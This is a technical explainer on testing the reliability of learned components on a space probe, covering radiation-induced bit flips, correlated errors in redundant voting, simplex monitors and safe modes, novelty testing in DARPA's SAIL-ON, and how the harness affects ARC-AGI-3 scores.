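| 5% | 1.62 | 2.04 |
| 10% | 1.43 | 2.06 |
| 50% | 1.07 | 1.96 |

The advantage over SECDED depends on the assumptions about bursts, in which one strike flips several bits. If only 10% of strikes cause bursts, SECDED tolerates more damage at the 5% level. SECDED also did better when less than about 1% of the bits had flipped. The repair needs two to two and a half times as much computing. The special training raised the error of an undamaged network by 0.3% in the median case and 12% in the worst.

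At that worst-case rate of $10^{-6}$ upsets per bit per day, Ma and Bloom calculate that the unprotected network's error would rise by 5% after 1.7 years and the self-healing network's after 6.0 years. With SECDED, the same rise would take 5.2 years, without the 12% penalty at the start. At the lower rate *Safe-NEureka* gives for low orbit, even the unprotected network would take about 3,500 years.

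For the probe, ordinary rewriting seems the better first choice. Daily rewriting would limit flipped bits to at most one in ten million in the illustrative case, thousands of times less damage than the simulations covered. Even during an extreme solar event, hourly rewriting would keep the share of flipped bits below 0.05%, less than it took to raise error by 5% in any of the six unprotected networks. Self-healing is more attractive where a spacecraft has neither error-correcting memory nor a trusted copy of the weights. Its engineers would still need other evidence about rare failures, because Ma and Bloom report the median over 400 random patterns of damage, and the one pattern that occurs on a mission could be worse than the median.

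## Evaluating redundancy, monitors and safe modes

Error correction and rewriting cannot prevent every wrong answer, and they do not fix mistakes a network learned in training. Engineers therefore add parts that can outvote a learned component, overrule it or switch the spacecraft to a simpler state. A mission can then be far more reliable than the component alone, if these parts work in the situations where the component fails.

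### Two-of-three voting

In two-of-three voting, three computers answer the same question and the system acts on the majority answer. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the next picture shows an obstacle, the vote is wrong when at least two computers are wrong. Suppose each is wrong with probability $p$ and their mistakes are independent. Exactly two are wrong with probability $3p^2(1-p)$ and all three with probability $p^3$, so the vote is wrong with probability

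$$3p^2-2p^3\approx 3p^2.$$

The five-year probe needs a failure probability of $1.95\times10^{-8}$ per decision. If their mistakes were independent, three networks could reach this target with each wrong once in 12,400 decisions. Showing that each network meets that error rate at 95% confidence takes about 37,000 failure-free decisions per network, compared with 154 million to show the target directly. One person could label 37,000 pictures in about 50 hours.

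The benefit of redundancy depends on whether the programs fail independently. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives an example with three programs that each run once a second and fail with probability $10^{-6}$ per run. If the failures are independent, the voted system fails within an hour with probability $1.08\times10^{-8}$. Without independence, Butler and Finelli say, the probability could be anywhere from zero to about $10^{-2}$. The true upper limit is about half that, because two programs must fail in the same run to produce a wrong vote, but it is still 500,000 times the probability with independent failures.

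Butler and Finelli consider independence reasonable for physical faults if the computers have separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding. But three copies of one frozen network all make errors on the same pictures. This is a common-cause failure, in which several redundant parts fail for the same reason. Prokop (2023), NASA's technical fellow for software, warns of it in spacecraft whose designers replicate the hardware but not the software. Ariane 5's main and backup computers failed this way. If the probe carried three identical copies that were each wrong once in 12,400 decisions, it would make about 212 wrong decisions in five years, whereas a calculation that assumes independent errors predicts 0.05.

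### Why separately trained networks fail together

Engineers could instead train three networks separately, starting from different random parameters or using different pictures. The networks would no longer be identical, but a rock half hidden in shadow would still be harder for all of them than a rock in full sun. Eckhardt and Lee analyzed the consequences in 1985 for programs written by separate teams, and their argument also applies to networks.

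Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a newly trained network gets input $x$ wrong. This is the difficulty of the input. For one fixed input, two separately trained networks fail independently, so both are wrong with probability $\theta(x)^2$. The average over all the inputs of the operational profile is

$$P(\text{both wrong})=\mathrm{E}[\theta^2]=(\mathrm{E}[\theta])^2+\mathrm{Var}[\theta].$$

The first term is the square of the mean failure probability, which is how often two networks would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. When some inputs are harder than others, separately trained networks therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

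Suppose 1% of inputs each have a 10% chance of making a network fail, and the rest never do. The mean failure probability is 0.001. Two such networks both fail with probability $0.01\times0.1^2=10^{-4}$, a hundred times the $10^{-6}$ expected if their failures were independent.

| Event | Independent mistakes | 1% hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One given network is wrong | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-3}$ |
| Two given networks are both wrong | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-4}$ |
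| The majority of three is wrong | $3\times10^{-6}$ | $2.8\times10^{-4}$ |

Voting therefore makes this system about 3.6 times as reliable, rather than 330 times. If the probe's inputs followed the same pattern, with each network failing on a tenth of the hard inputs, each network could be wrong at most once in 14 million decisions.

Adding networks to a vote helps on inputs that most networks get right, but makes a wrong majority more likely on inputs that most get wrong. For example, networks trained only on pictures taken at noon would probably agree that a long evening shadow is a rock, however many of them voted.

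Engineers gain more by making the versions find different inputs hard. If they develop versions $A$ and $B$ by different methods, each method has its own difficulty function, and

$$P(\text{both wrong})=\mathrm{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathrm{E}[\theta_B]+\mathrm{Cov}[\theta_A,\theta_B].$$

The covariance can be negative, in which case the pair does better than two independent systems would. A laser range-finder does not depend on sunlight, so long shadows that confuse a camera network should hardly affect it, though thick dust might make both fail. NASA's OSIRIS-REx, which collected a sample from an asteroid, had two independent guidance systems for its final approach, according to *AI Space Cortex* (Touma, Daş and colleagues, 2025).

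Both formulas describe an average over all the versions the developers might have produced. The particular networks on board may share more or fewer mistakes than the average, so engineers have to test them together.

### What experiments can show about shared errors

Knight and Leveson tested directly whether versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average. If the failures were independent, two or more versions would be expected to fail together on at most about 170 inputs. The actual number was so much greater that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and other researchers later confirmed the result.

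The experiment worked because the programs were unreliable enough to fail together often. Butler and Finelli argue that no such experiment could establish independence for very reliable programs. In their example, each version fails with probability $10^{-5}$ per hour. If versions failed independently, coincident failures would occur at around $10^{-10}$ per hour. If the true rate were $10^{-7}$, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing no coincident failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

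The probe's engineers also can't avoid the problem by measuring each version separately. Any two versions that fail together defeat the vote, so the probability that they do can't exceed the failure probability of the whole system. Showing that this probability is small enough takes about as much testing as showing that the system is reliable. The engineers can do this testing in simulation, but a direct test of all three networks and their vote takes as many decisions as a test of a single network, so the vote may make the probe more reliable without reducing the testing needed to demonstrate its reliability.

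Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If three models voted on an answer and only one was right, it would often be outvoted.

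Repeated runs of one model are even less independent. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of succeeding on each METR task where its results were mixed, two runs would both fail on 42% of the tasks near its time horizon, compared with 25% if their failures were independent.

### A simple controller in reserve

The simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a much simpler one that engineers can verify, so it does not rely on several versions being equally good. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine while the simple one stands by. A runtime monitor checks each command from the complex controller to determine whether the simple one could still bring the machine to safety afterwards. If it could not, the monitor blocks the command and switches control to the simple controller.

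For a rover, the simple controller might just brake. Let $L$ be the distance to the nearest object that a laser range-finder detects, $\tau$ the time until the monitor's next check and $a$ the rover's braking deceleration. The monitor lets the network drive at speed $v$ only if

$$v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}\le L.$$

The engineers then don't need to know how often the network overlooks a rock, because the rover can always stop in time, but they must verify the range-finder, the monitor, the brakes and the values of $\tau$ and $a$. The guarantee covers only the hazards in the rule. Soft sand reflects a laser like firm ground, so this monitor would not stop the rover from driving into it.

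A monitor is harder to verify if it has to check something that no short formula describes, such as whether a picture is too unusual for the network. The monitor may then contain a learned component, and engineers have to estimate how often the monitor is wrong.

### Coverage and false alarms

Two numbers describe such a monitor. Its *coverage* $c$ is the share of dangerous wrong decisions that it catches in time. Its *false-alarm rate* $f$ is the chance that it intervenes when the decision was fine. A third number, $r$, belongs to the fallback, and is the chance that switching to it loses the mission. If $p$ is the probability of a dangerous wrong decision, the chance of losing the mission at any one decision is

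$$p(1-c)+\big(pc+(1-p)f\big)\,r.$$

The first term comes from mistakes that the monitor misses, and the second from all its interventions, needed or not.

With a perfectly safe fallback, coverage of 99% would let the probe's network make a hundred times as many dangerous mistakes, or one in about 513,000 decisions. A real fallback carries some risk, and false alarms make the probe use it often. One false alarm per 10,000 decisions would cause about 263 needless interventions over 2.63 million decisions. The table assumes that these interventions may use up half of the probe's allowance of 0.05 expected fatal failures.

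| False-alarm rate | Needless interventions in five years | Acceptable chance of loss per intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,630 | 1 in 103,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 263 | 1 in 10,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 26 | 1 in 1,030 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.6 | 1 in 103 |

Most alarms would also be false. A network that makes 50 mistakes in five years is acceptable if only one mistake in a thousand is fatal. Its monitor would raise at most 50 correct alarms in that time, against 263 false ones. Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but this also reduces its coverage.

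The false-alarm rate is fairly easy to measure, because almost any run of ordinary operation includes many good decisions. Coverage is much harder to measure, because it requires dangerous mistakes for the monitor to catch. Showing 99% coverage with 95% confidence requires the monitor to catch 299 of them without missing one. If the network makes one dangerous mistake in every 513,000 decisions, collecting 299 takes about 153 million decisions, practically the same number as the direct test without a monitor.

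Testers can save time by provoking mistakes, for example with darkened pictures or injected faults. They then measure the monitor's coverage of those mistakes, which may differ from its coverage of the ones that occur in flight. Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning applies here too. If a monitor learned from the same pictures as the network, the same scenes are likely to mislead both. The monitor's coverage could average 99% in the laboratory but be close to zero for scenes with evening shadows.

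### Evaluations of monitors for learned components

Several recent experiments show how much a monitor's coverage depends on what it measures and when. In Memon and colleagues' proton-beam test, a monitor that used only the program's speed, the system log and the power readings would have caught none of the 39 wrong "bird" answers. An alarm triggered by 20 identical answers would have caught about half of them, but it would also give false alarms whenever a rover crossed a wide empty plain.

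The timing of an alarm matters as much. The drift alarm that Nguyen and colleagues tested in 2025 judges a whole batch of inputs, so it may reveal that a network has become unreliable but cannot stop a fatal decision in the middle of a batch. In Geng and colleagues' satellite simulation, the rule-based loop reacted only after most of the images had passed through the filter. An alarm that late may help engineers plan the next mission, but it adds little to coverage on the current one.

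Touma and colleagues evaluate monitoring and recovery together, in a control system for a robotic lander on an icy moon. A fault detector uses a model of the robot to detect abnormal behaviour and identify which part caused it. The control system then selects a response, ranging from a simple retry to recalibrating a damaged arm. The researchers ran the system on a lander with a robot arm at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and introduced anomalies while the lander collected samples.

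Testing on real hardware is a clear advance on simulation alone, because real joints and sensors go wrong in ways that a simulator may leave out. But the researchers chose the anomalies, so the experiment is better evidence about faults they expected than about others. Unlike simplex, the design also uses large language models to reason about telemetry, so part of the system that has to respond to faults is itself complex and hard to verify.

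### When the fallback is unsafe

Stopping is usually safe for a rover on level ground in daylight, but much less safe on a slope or where its solar panels will be in shadow for weeks. During a landing, a spacecraft that switches off its non-essential parts and waits for instructions will crash.

The value of $r$ therefore changes during a mission, and the false-alarm rate may change too. Suppose the probe ends its flight with a seven-minute landing, during which any intervention is fatal. At one false alarm per 10,000 decisions, the landing's seven decisions add a risk of 0.07%. But pictures taken during landing look different from those taken during the cruise. If this raises the false-alarm rate to one in 100, the risk becomes 6.8%, more than the probe's whole allowance. The engineers could disable the monitor for those seven minutes, but then nothing would catch the network's mistakes,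 which are most dangerous during landing.

Some fallbacks cause harm gradually, such as a safe mode that interrupts thrust on a spacecraft with electric propulsion. The spacecraft may have to thrust for months, and it drifts off course during each interruption. *Initial Guess Generation for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design with Robustness to Missed-Thrust-Events* (2025) studies a route whose longest unbroken period of thrust lasts about 276 days. Past missions suggest a 69% chance of at least one safe mode in that time, so designers look for routes that the spacecraft can still complete after an interruption.

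### How often spacecraft retreat

That 69% comes from JPL engineers' database of 240 safe-mode entries by 21 interplanetary spacecraft, starting with Galileo, launched in 1989. In *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, Pujari, Imken and Lightsey fit Weibull curves to the times between entries and to the recovery times. The average time between entries is 245 days, and the average recovery takes about 56 hours. Based on the curves, a spacecraft has an 80% chance of entering safe mode again within 400 days and a 71.5% chance of recovering within three days.

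A probe with this record would enter safe mode about seven times in five years. Pujari and colleagues also simulate a six-year Mars mission, including both the delay before ground controllers notice a problem and 12 hours to restore normal operations. In all but the worst 0.3% of simulated missions, the spacecraft enters safe mode no more than 19 times and loses no more than 82 days in total.

The probe makes about 353,000 decisions in 245 days, so a monitor with one false alarm per 10,000 decisions would trigger safe mode about 35 times as often as all other causes combined do on a typical spacecraft. If each recovery took 56 hours, false alarms would keep the probe in safe mode for about a quarter of its mission.

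The database sorts causes into environment, hardware, software, operations and unknown. In 2007, a cosmic ray tripped a power switch on Cassini, NASA's Saturn orbiter, while it was sending home data from a flyby. The resulting safe mode disrupted the transmission and cancelled the remaining commands, although the spacecraft was healthy (Lakdawalla, 2007, *Cassini went into safe mode, but everything is OK*). When the Mars rover Curiosity entered safe mode one July, early evidence pointed to a mismatch between its camera software and the data-processing software in its main computer, according to R&D World. Juno entered safe mode in 2025 during its 71st close approach to Jupiter (SatNews, 2025, *NASA's Juno back to normal operations after entering safe mode*).

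Individual spacecraft vary widely around these averages. The Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter entered safe mode four times between February and August 2009, and in three of those cases its computer had rebooted spontaneously, according to JPL's *Mars Orbiter Puts Itself in Safe Mode Again*. Cassini entered safe mode only twice in its first six years at Saturn; JPL's *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft* describes the second time.

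This may explain why the fitted rate of safe modes falls as time passes since the last one. *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, 2018) compares the fall to the early failures of new equipment. But the time is counted afresh after every safe mode, even on an old spacecraft. An unsolved fault that keeps coming back would produce the same curve. So would a mixture of spacecraft that enter safe mode often and ones that rarely do, just as a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make an AI agent's average failure rate fall. In either case, a spacecraft that has just left safe mode is more likely than average to enter it again soon.

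Although the total is 240, Pujari counts only about 180 usable gaps and 120 usable recovery times, and notes that the recovery times are usually overestimates because few teams recorded them to the minute. The analysis also probably underestimates the average gap, because it leaves out the time between a spacecraft's last safe mode and the end of its record. Seven safe modes in five years is a reasonable estimate for planning, but the true average for a particular design could easily be half or twice that.

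### When nobody can end the safe mode

Cassini's programming put it into safe mode whenever it detected a condition that required action from controllers on the ground. The spacecraft then only had to stay powered, warm and able to receive commands while the controllers found out what was wrong. The 56-hour average measures how quickly they succeeded, but not how the spacecraft would have managed without them.

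Waiting in safe mode for instructions can harm a mission even where the ground can help. A lander on Jupiter's moon Europa would have a limited battery and suffer constant radiation damage. Touma and colleagues note that, without a relay in orbit, it could communicate with Earth for only about 40 hours in every 85. A machine with no command link at all, like AstroForge's planned asteroid probe, would never leave a safe mode that lacked an automatic exit, and its mission would eventually fail.

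Restarting and carrying on is likely to work only if the cause of the fault has gone. It would probably have worked for Cassini's tripped switch, because the cosmic ray had gone. It would not fix a software mismatch, which would return after every restart, or help with an unfamiliar landscape that still filled the camera's view. Engineers therefore have to limit the number of restarts and decide what the system should do after the last one. A rover might switch from its neural network to the simple controller, driving slowly and only over ground that the range-finder shows to be flat. It would do less science, so the sponsors would have to say beforehand whether that still counts as a working mission.

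Automatic recovery also needs its own reliability figure. If the probe enters safe mode about seven times and the entire 5% allowance is assigned to failed recoveries, at most about one recovery in 140 can fail. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 430 successful recoveries in a row, nearly twice the number of safe-mode entries in the database. Engineers can run that many in a simulator, but they can only simulate causes they have thought of.

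## Testing responses to conditions nobody foresaw

Nobody can deliberately test how a system responds to a condition they have not thought of. Once a probe's engineers have thought of a dust storm and simulated it, for example, it is no longer an unforeseen condition.

### Hiding the test from the developers

To test a system on conditions its developers did not foresee, a separate team usually invents novelties and keeps them secret. These are new to the system and its developers, though not to the testers. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used this method in a large programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), which ran from 2019 to 2023. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) explains that the people who designed an AI agent had often also evaluated it, so the novelties were not truly unanticipated.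 SAIL-ON put a firewall between the ten teams that built agents and the six that tested them. It also required each agent to work in several domains.

An independent team could do the same with real hardware. Touma and colleagues chose the anomalies themselves in the lander tests at JPL, but an independent team could have secretly loosened a joint of the robot arm or replaced the soil under it.

Even when tests are kept secret from the developers, the testers may overlook the same conditions the developers did, because they have often read the same textbooks. Two teams can roughly estimate how many conditions they have missed by working separately and comparing their lists. Suppose one team lists 50 possible conditions and the other lists 40, with 20 on both lists. The second team thought of 40% of the first team's conditions. If it also thought of 40% of all conditions, there are 100 in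 total, and 30 are on neither list. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and counting the marked ones in a later catch. But people tend to think of the same obvious conditions, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

A secret novelty is also hard to reuse, because developers can prepare for it once they know what it was. Holder and colleagues consider secrecy essential, but add that it makes results difficult for peer reviewers to verify. And an invented novelty gives no information about how often anything like it will happen on the mission.

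### How often something new turns up

If many kinds of scene appear only once in a record of past observations, there are probably other kinds that have not appeared yet. The Good–Turing estimate quantifies this. Alan Turing devised it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Sort the observations into kinds, and let $\pi_j$ be the probability that an observation is of kind $j$. After $n$ independent observations, kind $j$ is still missing with probability $(1-\pi_j)^n$. The average chance that the next observation is of a new kind is therefore

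$$M_n=\sum_j \pi_j(1-\pi_j)^n.$$

Now take $n+1$ observations. Kind $j$ turns up exactly once among them with probability $(n+1)\,\pi_j(1-\pi_j)^n$, so the expected number of kinds seen once is $(n+1)M_n$. Dividing the number of kinds seen once by the number of observations therefore gives $M_n$ on average. For large $n$ one more observation makes little difference, so engineers can use

$$M_n\approx\frac{N_1}{n},$$

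where $N_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in the $n$ observations they have.

If 40 kinds of scene each appear exactly once in a sample of 10,000 pictures, the chance that the next picture shows a new kind is about 0.4%. If 20 other kinds each appear exactly twice, the 95% margin of error on that estimate is about ±0.18 percentage points. At 0.4%, about 10,500 of the probe's 2.63 million decisions would involve kinds of scene missing from the sample. To keep the expected number of fatal mistakes on these decisions within the probe's whole allowance of 0.05, the average chance of a fatal mistake on each could be at most 1 in 210,000.

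The estimate depends on what counts as a kind. If every picture is its own kind, all 10,000 kinds are seen once and the estimate is 100%, but if the only kinds are day and night, the estimate is zero. The most useful grouping would put pictures in the same kind when the network tends to get them right or wrong together, but engineers can check this only for kinds they have tested.

Observations that are not independent also distort the estimate. A rover that takes 20 pictures of every scene will never photograph a kind exactly once, so the estimate is zero however many new scenes it finds. Its engineers should count scenes instead. If the 10,000 pictures show 500 scenes, and 40 kinds appear in one scene each, the estimated chance that the next scene shows a new kind is 8%. The estimate fails if the environment changes, because pictures taken during the cruise can't be used to estimate how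 many unfamiliar things are at the landing site.

Even in a stable environment, the sample gives little information about how many new kinds a long mission will bring. Let $N_k$ be the number of kinds seen exactly $k$ times. The expected number of new kinds in a further $tn$ observations is approximately

$$U(t)=tN_1-t^2N_2+t^3N_3-\cdots.$$

This works well if the new period is no longer than the old one. For larger $t$, the powers of $t$ magnify small random errors in the counts until the estimate is mostly error. Improved estimators can cover a longer period, up to a multiple of the sample that grows roughly with $\ln n$, which is about nine for 10,000 pictures. The probe's flight is far beyond that range, at 263 times the length of the sample.

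Seeing 40 kinds once and 20 kinds twice could mean that 40 kinds remain to be found, each appearing about once in 10,000 pictures. The same counts could just as well mean that ten somewhat more common kinds remain, along with 200,000 that each appear once in 100 million pictures. About 40 new kinds would appear during the flight in the first case, and about 5,200 in the second.

A frozen network would face about 10,500 unfamiliar decisions whether the mission brought 40 new kinds of conditions or 5,200, so the number of kinds hardly matters for it. A system that learns during the mission would do much better with 40, because it would meet each kind about 260 times. With 5,200, about half of its unfamiliar decisions would involve kinds that almost never return.

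### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system can respond cautiously to something new if it notices that the input is unfamiliar. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, lists anomaly detection among the methods for a world with unknown failure modes. An out-of-distribution detector scores each input by how unfamiliar it is. The score might be high when the network's confidence is low, or when the input lies far from all the training inputs in the network's internal representation. A score above a set threshold raises an alarm, so the detector is a kind of runtime monitor.

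Researchers often report a detector's AUC, which here is the chance that a novel input scores higher than a familiar one. They also report the share of familiar inputs it flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of novel ones. If that share is 5% and 0.4% of the probe's pictures are novel, 93% of the alarms will be false, and the probe will have about 131,000 false alarms in five years.

The engineers could raise the threshold until only one familiar picture in 10,000 sets off an alarm. But if the scores of familiar and novel pictures follow normal curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.98 would then catch only 21% of the novel ones. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that would be unusable on any mission.

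These results also apply only to the kinds of novelty in the test. A score that reacts to brightness and contrast will detect dust on the lens but may miss an unfamiliar rock in ordinary light. Developers who choose a score because it worked on dusty pictures are selecting it for its sensitivity to brightness and contrast. Some novelties, such as soft sand, may not change the picture at all, so a rover would have to detect them from wheel slip.

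Ten thousand dusty pictures can show how reliably a detector catches dust, but they count as only one sample when testers want to know how reliably it catches new kinds of novelty. If the testers draw 59 kinds at random from a large collection and the detector catches them all, they can be 95% confident that it would catch at least 95% of the kinds in that collection, though the collection contains only kinds that somebody thought of.

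### SAIL-ON's classes of novelty

SAIL-ON's teams tried to make their collection of novelties more systematic by sorting it into eight classes. Holder and colleagues illustrate the final version with changes to chess:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board has extra columns |
| Agents | The opponent plays a new opening |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops start in each other's places |
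| Interactions | Capturing a piece costs the player one too |
| Environment | All pieces shift forward a square every three turns |
| Goals | A player has to capture one piece of each type to win |
| Events | Captured pieces come back after a delay |

*Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) describes an earlier version that had "rules" instead of "environment". The teams also divided novelties into easy, medium and hard.

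The list covers much more than unfamiliar objects, so it is useful for checking a test plan. But it would need changes for a lone probe. Three of the eight classes (agents, actions and goals) concern other agents, which the probe is unlikely to meet. The programme also focused on false assumptions about the outside world, whereas a probe's unforeseen problems may come from its own hardware, such as a joint that sticks only in the cold.

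### Measuring the drop and the recovery

A SAIL-ON trial is a series of tasks, such as 100 games or a stream of images. The evaluators give the same series to the agent under test and to a baseline, a good conventional agent that has no means of adapting to novelty. Both start with ordinary tasks. The evaluators then introduce a novelty at a point unknown to the agent. They repeat the trial many times, introducing the novelty at different points.

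The baseline shows how much the novelty harms an agent that cannot adapt. If the baseline agent's performance does not fall, the novelty was harmless, and another agent's steady performance is little evidence that it can adapt.

Three measures describe detection: the share of trials in which the agent raises its first alarm only after the novelty arrives, the number of tasks it needs to detect the novelty in those trials, and the share of trials with a false alarm before then. *NovPhy* (2023), a test of physical reasoning in a version of the game Angry Birds, uses nearly the same definitions.

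An agent that notices only obvious changes may still have a very short detection delay, because the trials in which it noticed nothing do not count. The share of correct trials depends on how many tasks the agent does before the novelty arrives. With a 1% chance of a false alarm per task, at most 61% of trials can be correct if the novelty arrives after 50 tasks. Over a long mission that share would fall to nearly zero, so engineers would do better to count false alarms per year.

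The other five measures compare performance. Let $P_A$ be the performance of the agent under test and $P_B$ that of the baseline. Holder and colleagues define the reaction to novelty as

$$\mathrm{NRP}=\frac{P_{A,\text{after}}}{P_{B,\text{before}}}$$

and the improvement over the baseline as

$$\mathrm{PTI}=\frac{P_{A,\text{after}}}{P_{A,\text{after}}+P_{B,\text{after}}}.$$

A PTI of 0.5 means the agent did no better than the baseline. The evaluators calculate both measures for all tasks after the change and for the first 10% of those tasks. They also calculate PTI for the last 10%.

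Suppose all agents succeed at 80% of tasks before the change, and the baseline agent then falls to 30% and stays there. An adaptive agent also falls to 30%, but it recovers to 70% by the end and averages 60%. A robust agent never adapts, but it drops only to 70% because its method depends less on what changed.

| Measure | Adaptive agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| NRP, first 10% | 0.38 | 0.88 |
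| NRP, all tasks after the change | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| PTI, first 10% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| PTI, all tasks after the change | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| PTI, last 10% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The final level is the same, and only the early measures show the drop. None of the eight measures gives the recovery time directly, but testers can count the tasks until the agent is back to, say, 90% of its earlier performance. They should also report the raw success rates, because an agent that succeeds 2% of the time against the baseline's 1% has the same PTI as one that succeeds 60% of the time against 30%.

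On a mission, a single failure during adaptation can be permanent, and the averages don't show this risk. An agent that loses a game of Monopoly can start another. But if a rover needs 100 drives to adapt to a new kind of soil, and each drive has a 1% chance of trapping it for good, it has only a 37% chance of getting through all 100. Its engineers should care more about the total risk during adaptation than about how well the rover performs afterward.

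A retreat to safety can therefore be the best response. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) gives partial credit for retreating in a simulated attack. An agent scores 1 if it destroys the target without losing anyone on its own side, and 0.5 if it gives up the target but loses nobody within the time limit. The paper treats a score of 0.5 as a sign that the agent detected the novelty accurately. But an agent that retreated from every mission would get the same score without detecting anything, so testers also need trials in which nothing has changed.

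Introducing only one novelty per trial also limits what these tests can show about a mission that lasts years. Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, in *Challenges evaluation and opportunities for open world learning*, argue that a fully developed system should be antifragile, meaning that it gets better at handling disturbances by experiencing them, as the immune system does. Testing this would require several novelties in a row. The system could also get worse, since it may forget what it knew before when it learns something new.

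### What SAIL-ON found

By the end of the programme, each agent had to handle all eight classes in three domains and in a military simulation. Holder and colleagues do not give the full results, but they draw several lessons from the three main evaluations. How well agents performed after a change did not depend directly on how accurately they detected it, and some coped because their method was not sensitive to the change. Teams also developed ways to identify the kind of novelty, but this did not significantly help the agents adapt.

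One team's results in Monopoly illustrate the weak link between detection and performance. In each trial of 100 games, its agent played against three simple opponents, and an independent evaluator changed the game partway through. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, from 2021, reports nine combinations of novelty type and difficulty. The Monopoly paper includes these:

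| Novelty | Detection accuracy | Games won | Games won by best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | 64% |
| New class, easy | 40% | 71% | 58% |
| New class, hard | 48% | 29% | 43% |
| New attribute, medium | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| New attribute, hard | 75% | 62% | 46% |
| New representation, hard | 32% | 82% | 68% |

The agent detected hard new classes about twice as accurately as its best competitor, which scored 24%, but it won fewer games. Its win rate of 29% was barely above the 25% expected from four equally good players. With hard new representations, its detection accuracy was only 32%, but it won more games than usual. Detection results also transferred poorly. Within a single game, the agent's accuracy ranged from 32% to 90% across all nine combinations.

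The difficulty labels also predicted performance poorly. The agent won more games with "hard" new representations than with "easy" ones, and "medium" changes to attributes seem to have made the game easier for it. Holder and colleagues conclude that there is no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, partly because difficulty depends so much on the agent. If the probe passes a test labelled "hard", its engineers therefore learn little about how it would handle a novelty that looks easier to them.

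Holder and colleagues also found a fundamental difference between games and perception. An agent playing a game can try something and see what happens, while an image classifier has to ask for labels to find out whether it was right. A probe that only sorts pictures would have to ask Earth for those labels, which may take days. A rover can learn more by acting, for example by pressing one wheel into suspicious soil before driving on.

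### ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar games

SAIL-ON ended before the current generation of language-model agents. In a newer test, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), agents must learn small puzzle games without being given instructions or told the goal. An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and either presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell.

The designers avoided letters, numbers and recognisable objects so that general knowledge would help as little as possible. They also checked that the games differed, and considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. Of the 135 games, 25 are public and 110 private, and the private ones mostly use different mechanics. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to finish it on their first attempt.

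The score rewards learning with few actions. If people need $h$ actions for a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent gets $(h/a)^2$ of the credit, up to a cap slightly above the human score. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so in games with five levels, an agent that finished only the first level of each, as efficiently as a person, would score 6.7%.

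When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. The same model scored 99.9% on another harness that uses OpenAI's own context management. On that harness, at its highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

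Scores have risen further since then. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives these results in December:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

### Why the harness matters so much

The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can retain. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

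OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined this with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the standard harness, the model lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the model also lost its oldest observations. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in reporting high scores for its model, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra also found higher scores on OpenAI's harness. Astra scored 96.7% there with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% on the standard harness at maximum effort.

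The gap shows that the score depends on both the model and its memory software, so a probe's engineers have to test the complete system they will launch. They also have to protect the memory, because a reset that erased the agent's record could leave the agent much less able to handle an unfamiliar situation.

Comparisons between models need to use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the lower score came from the standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

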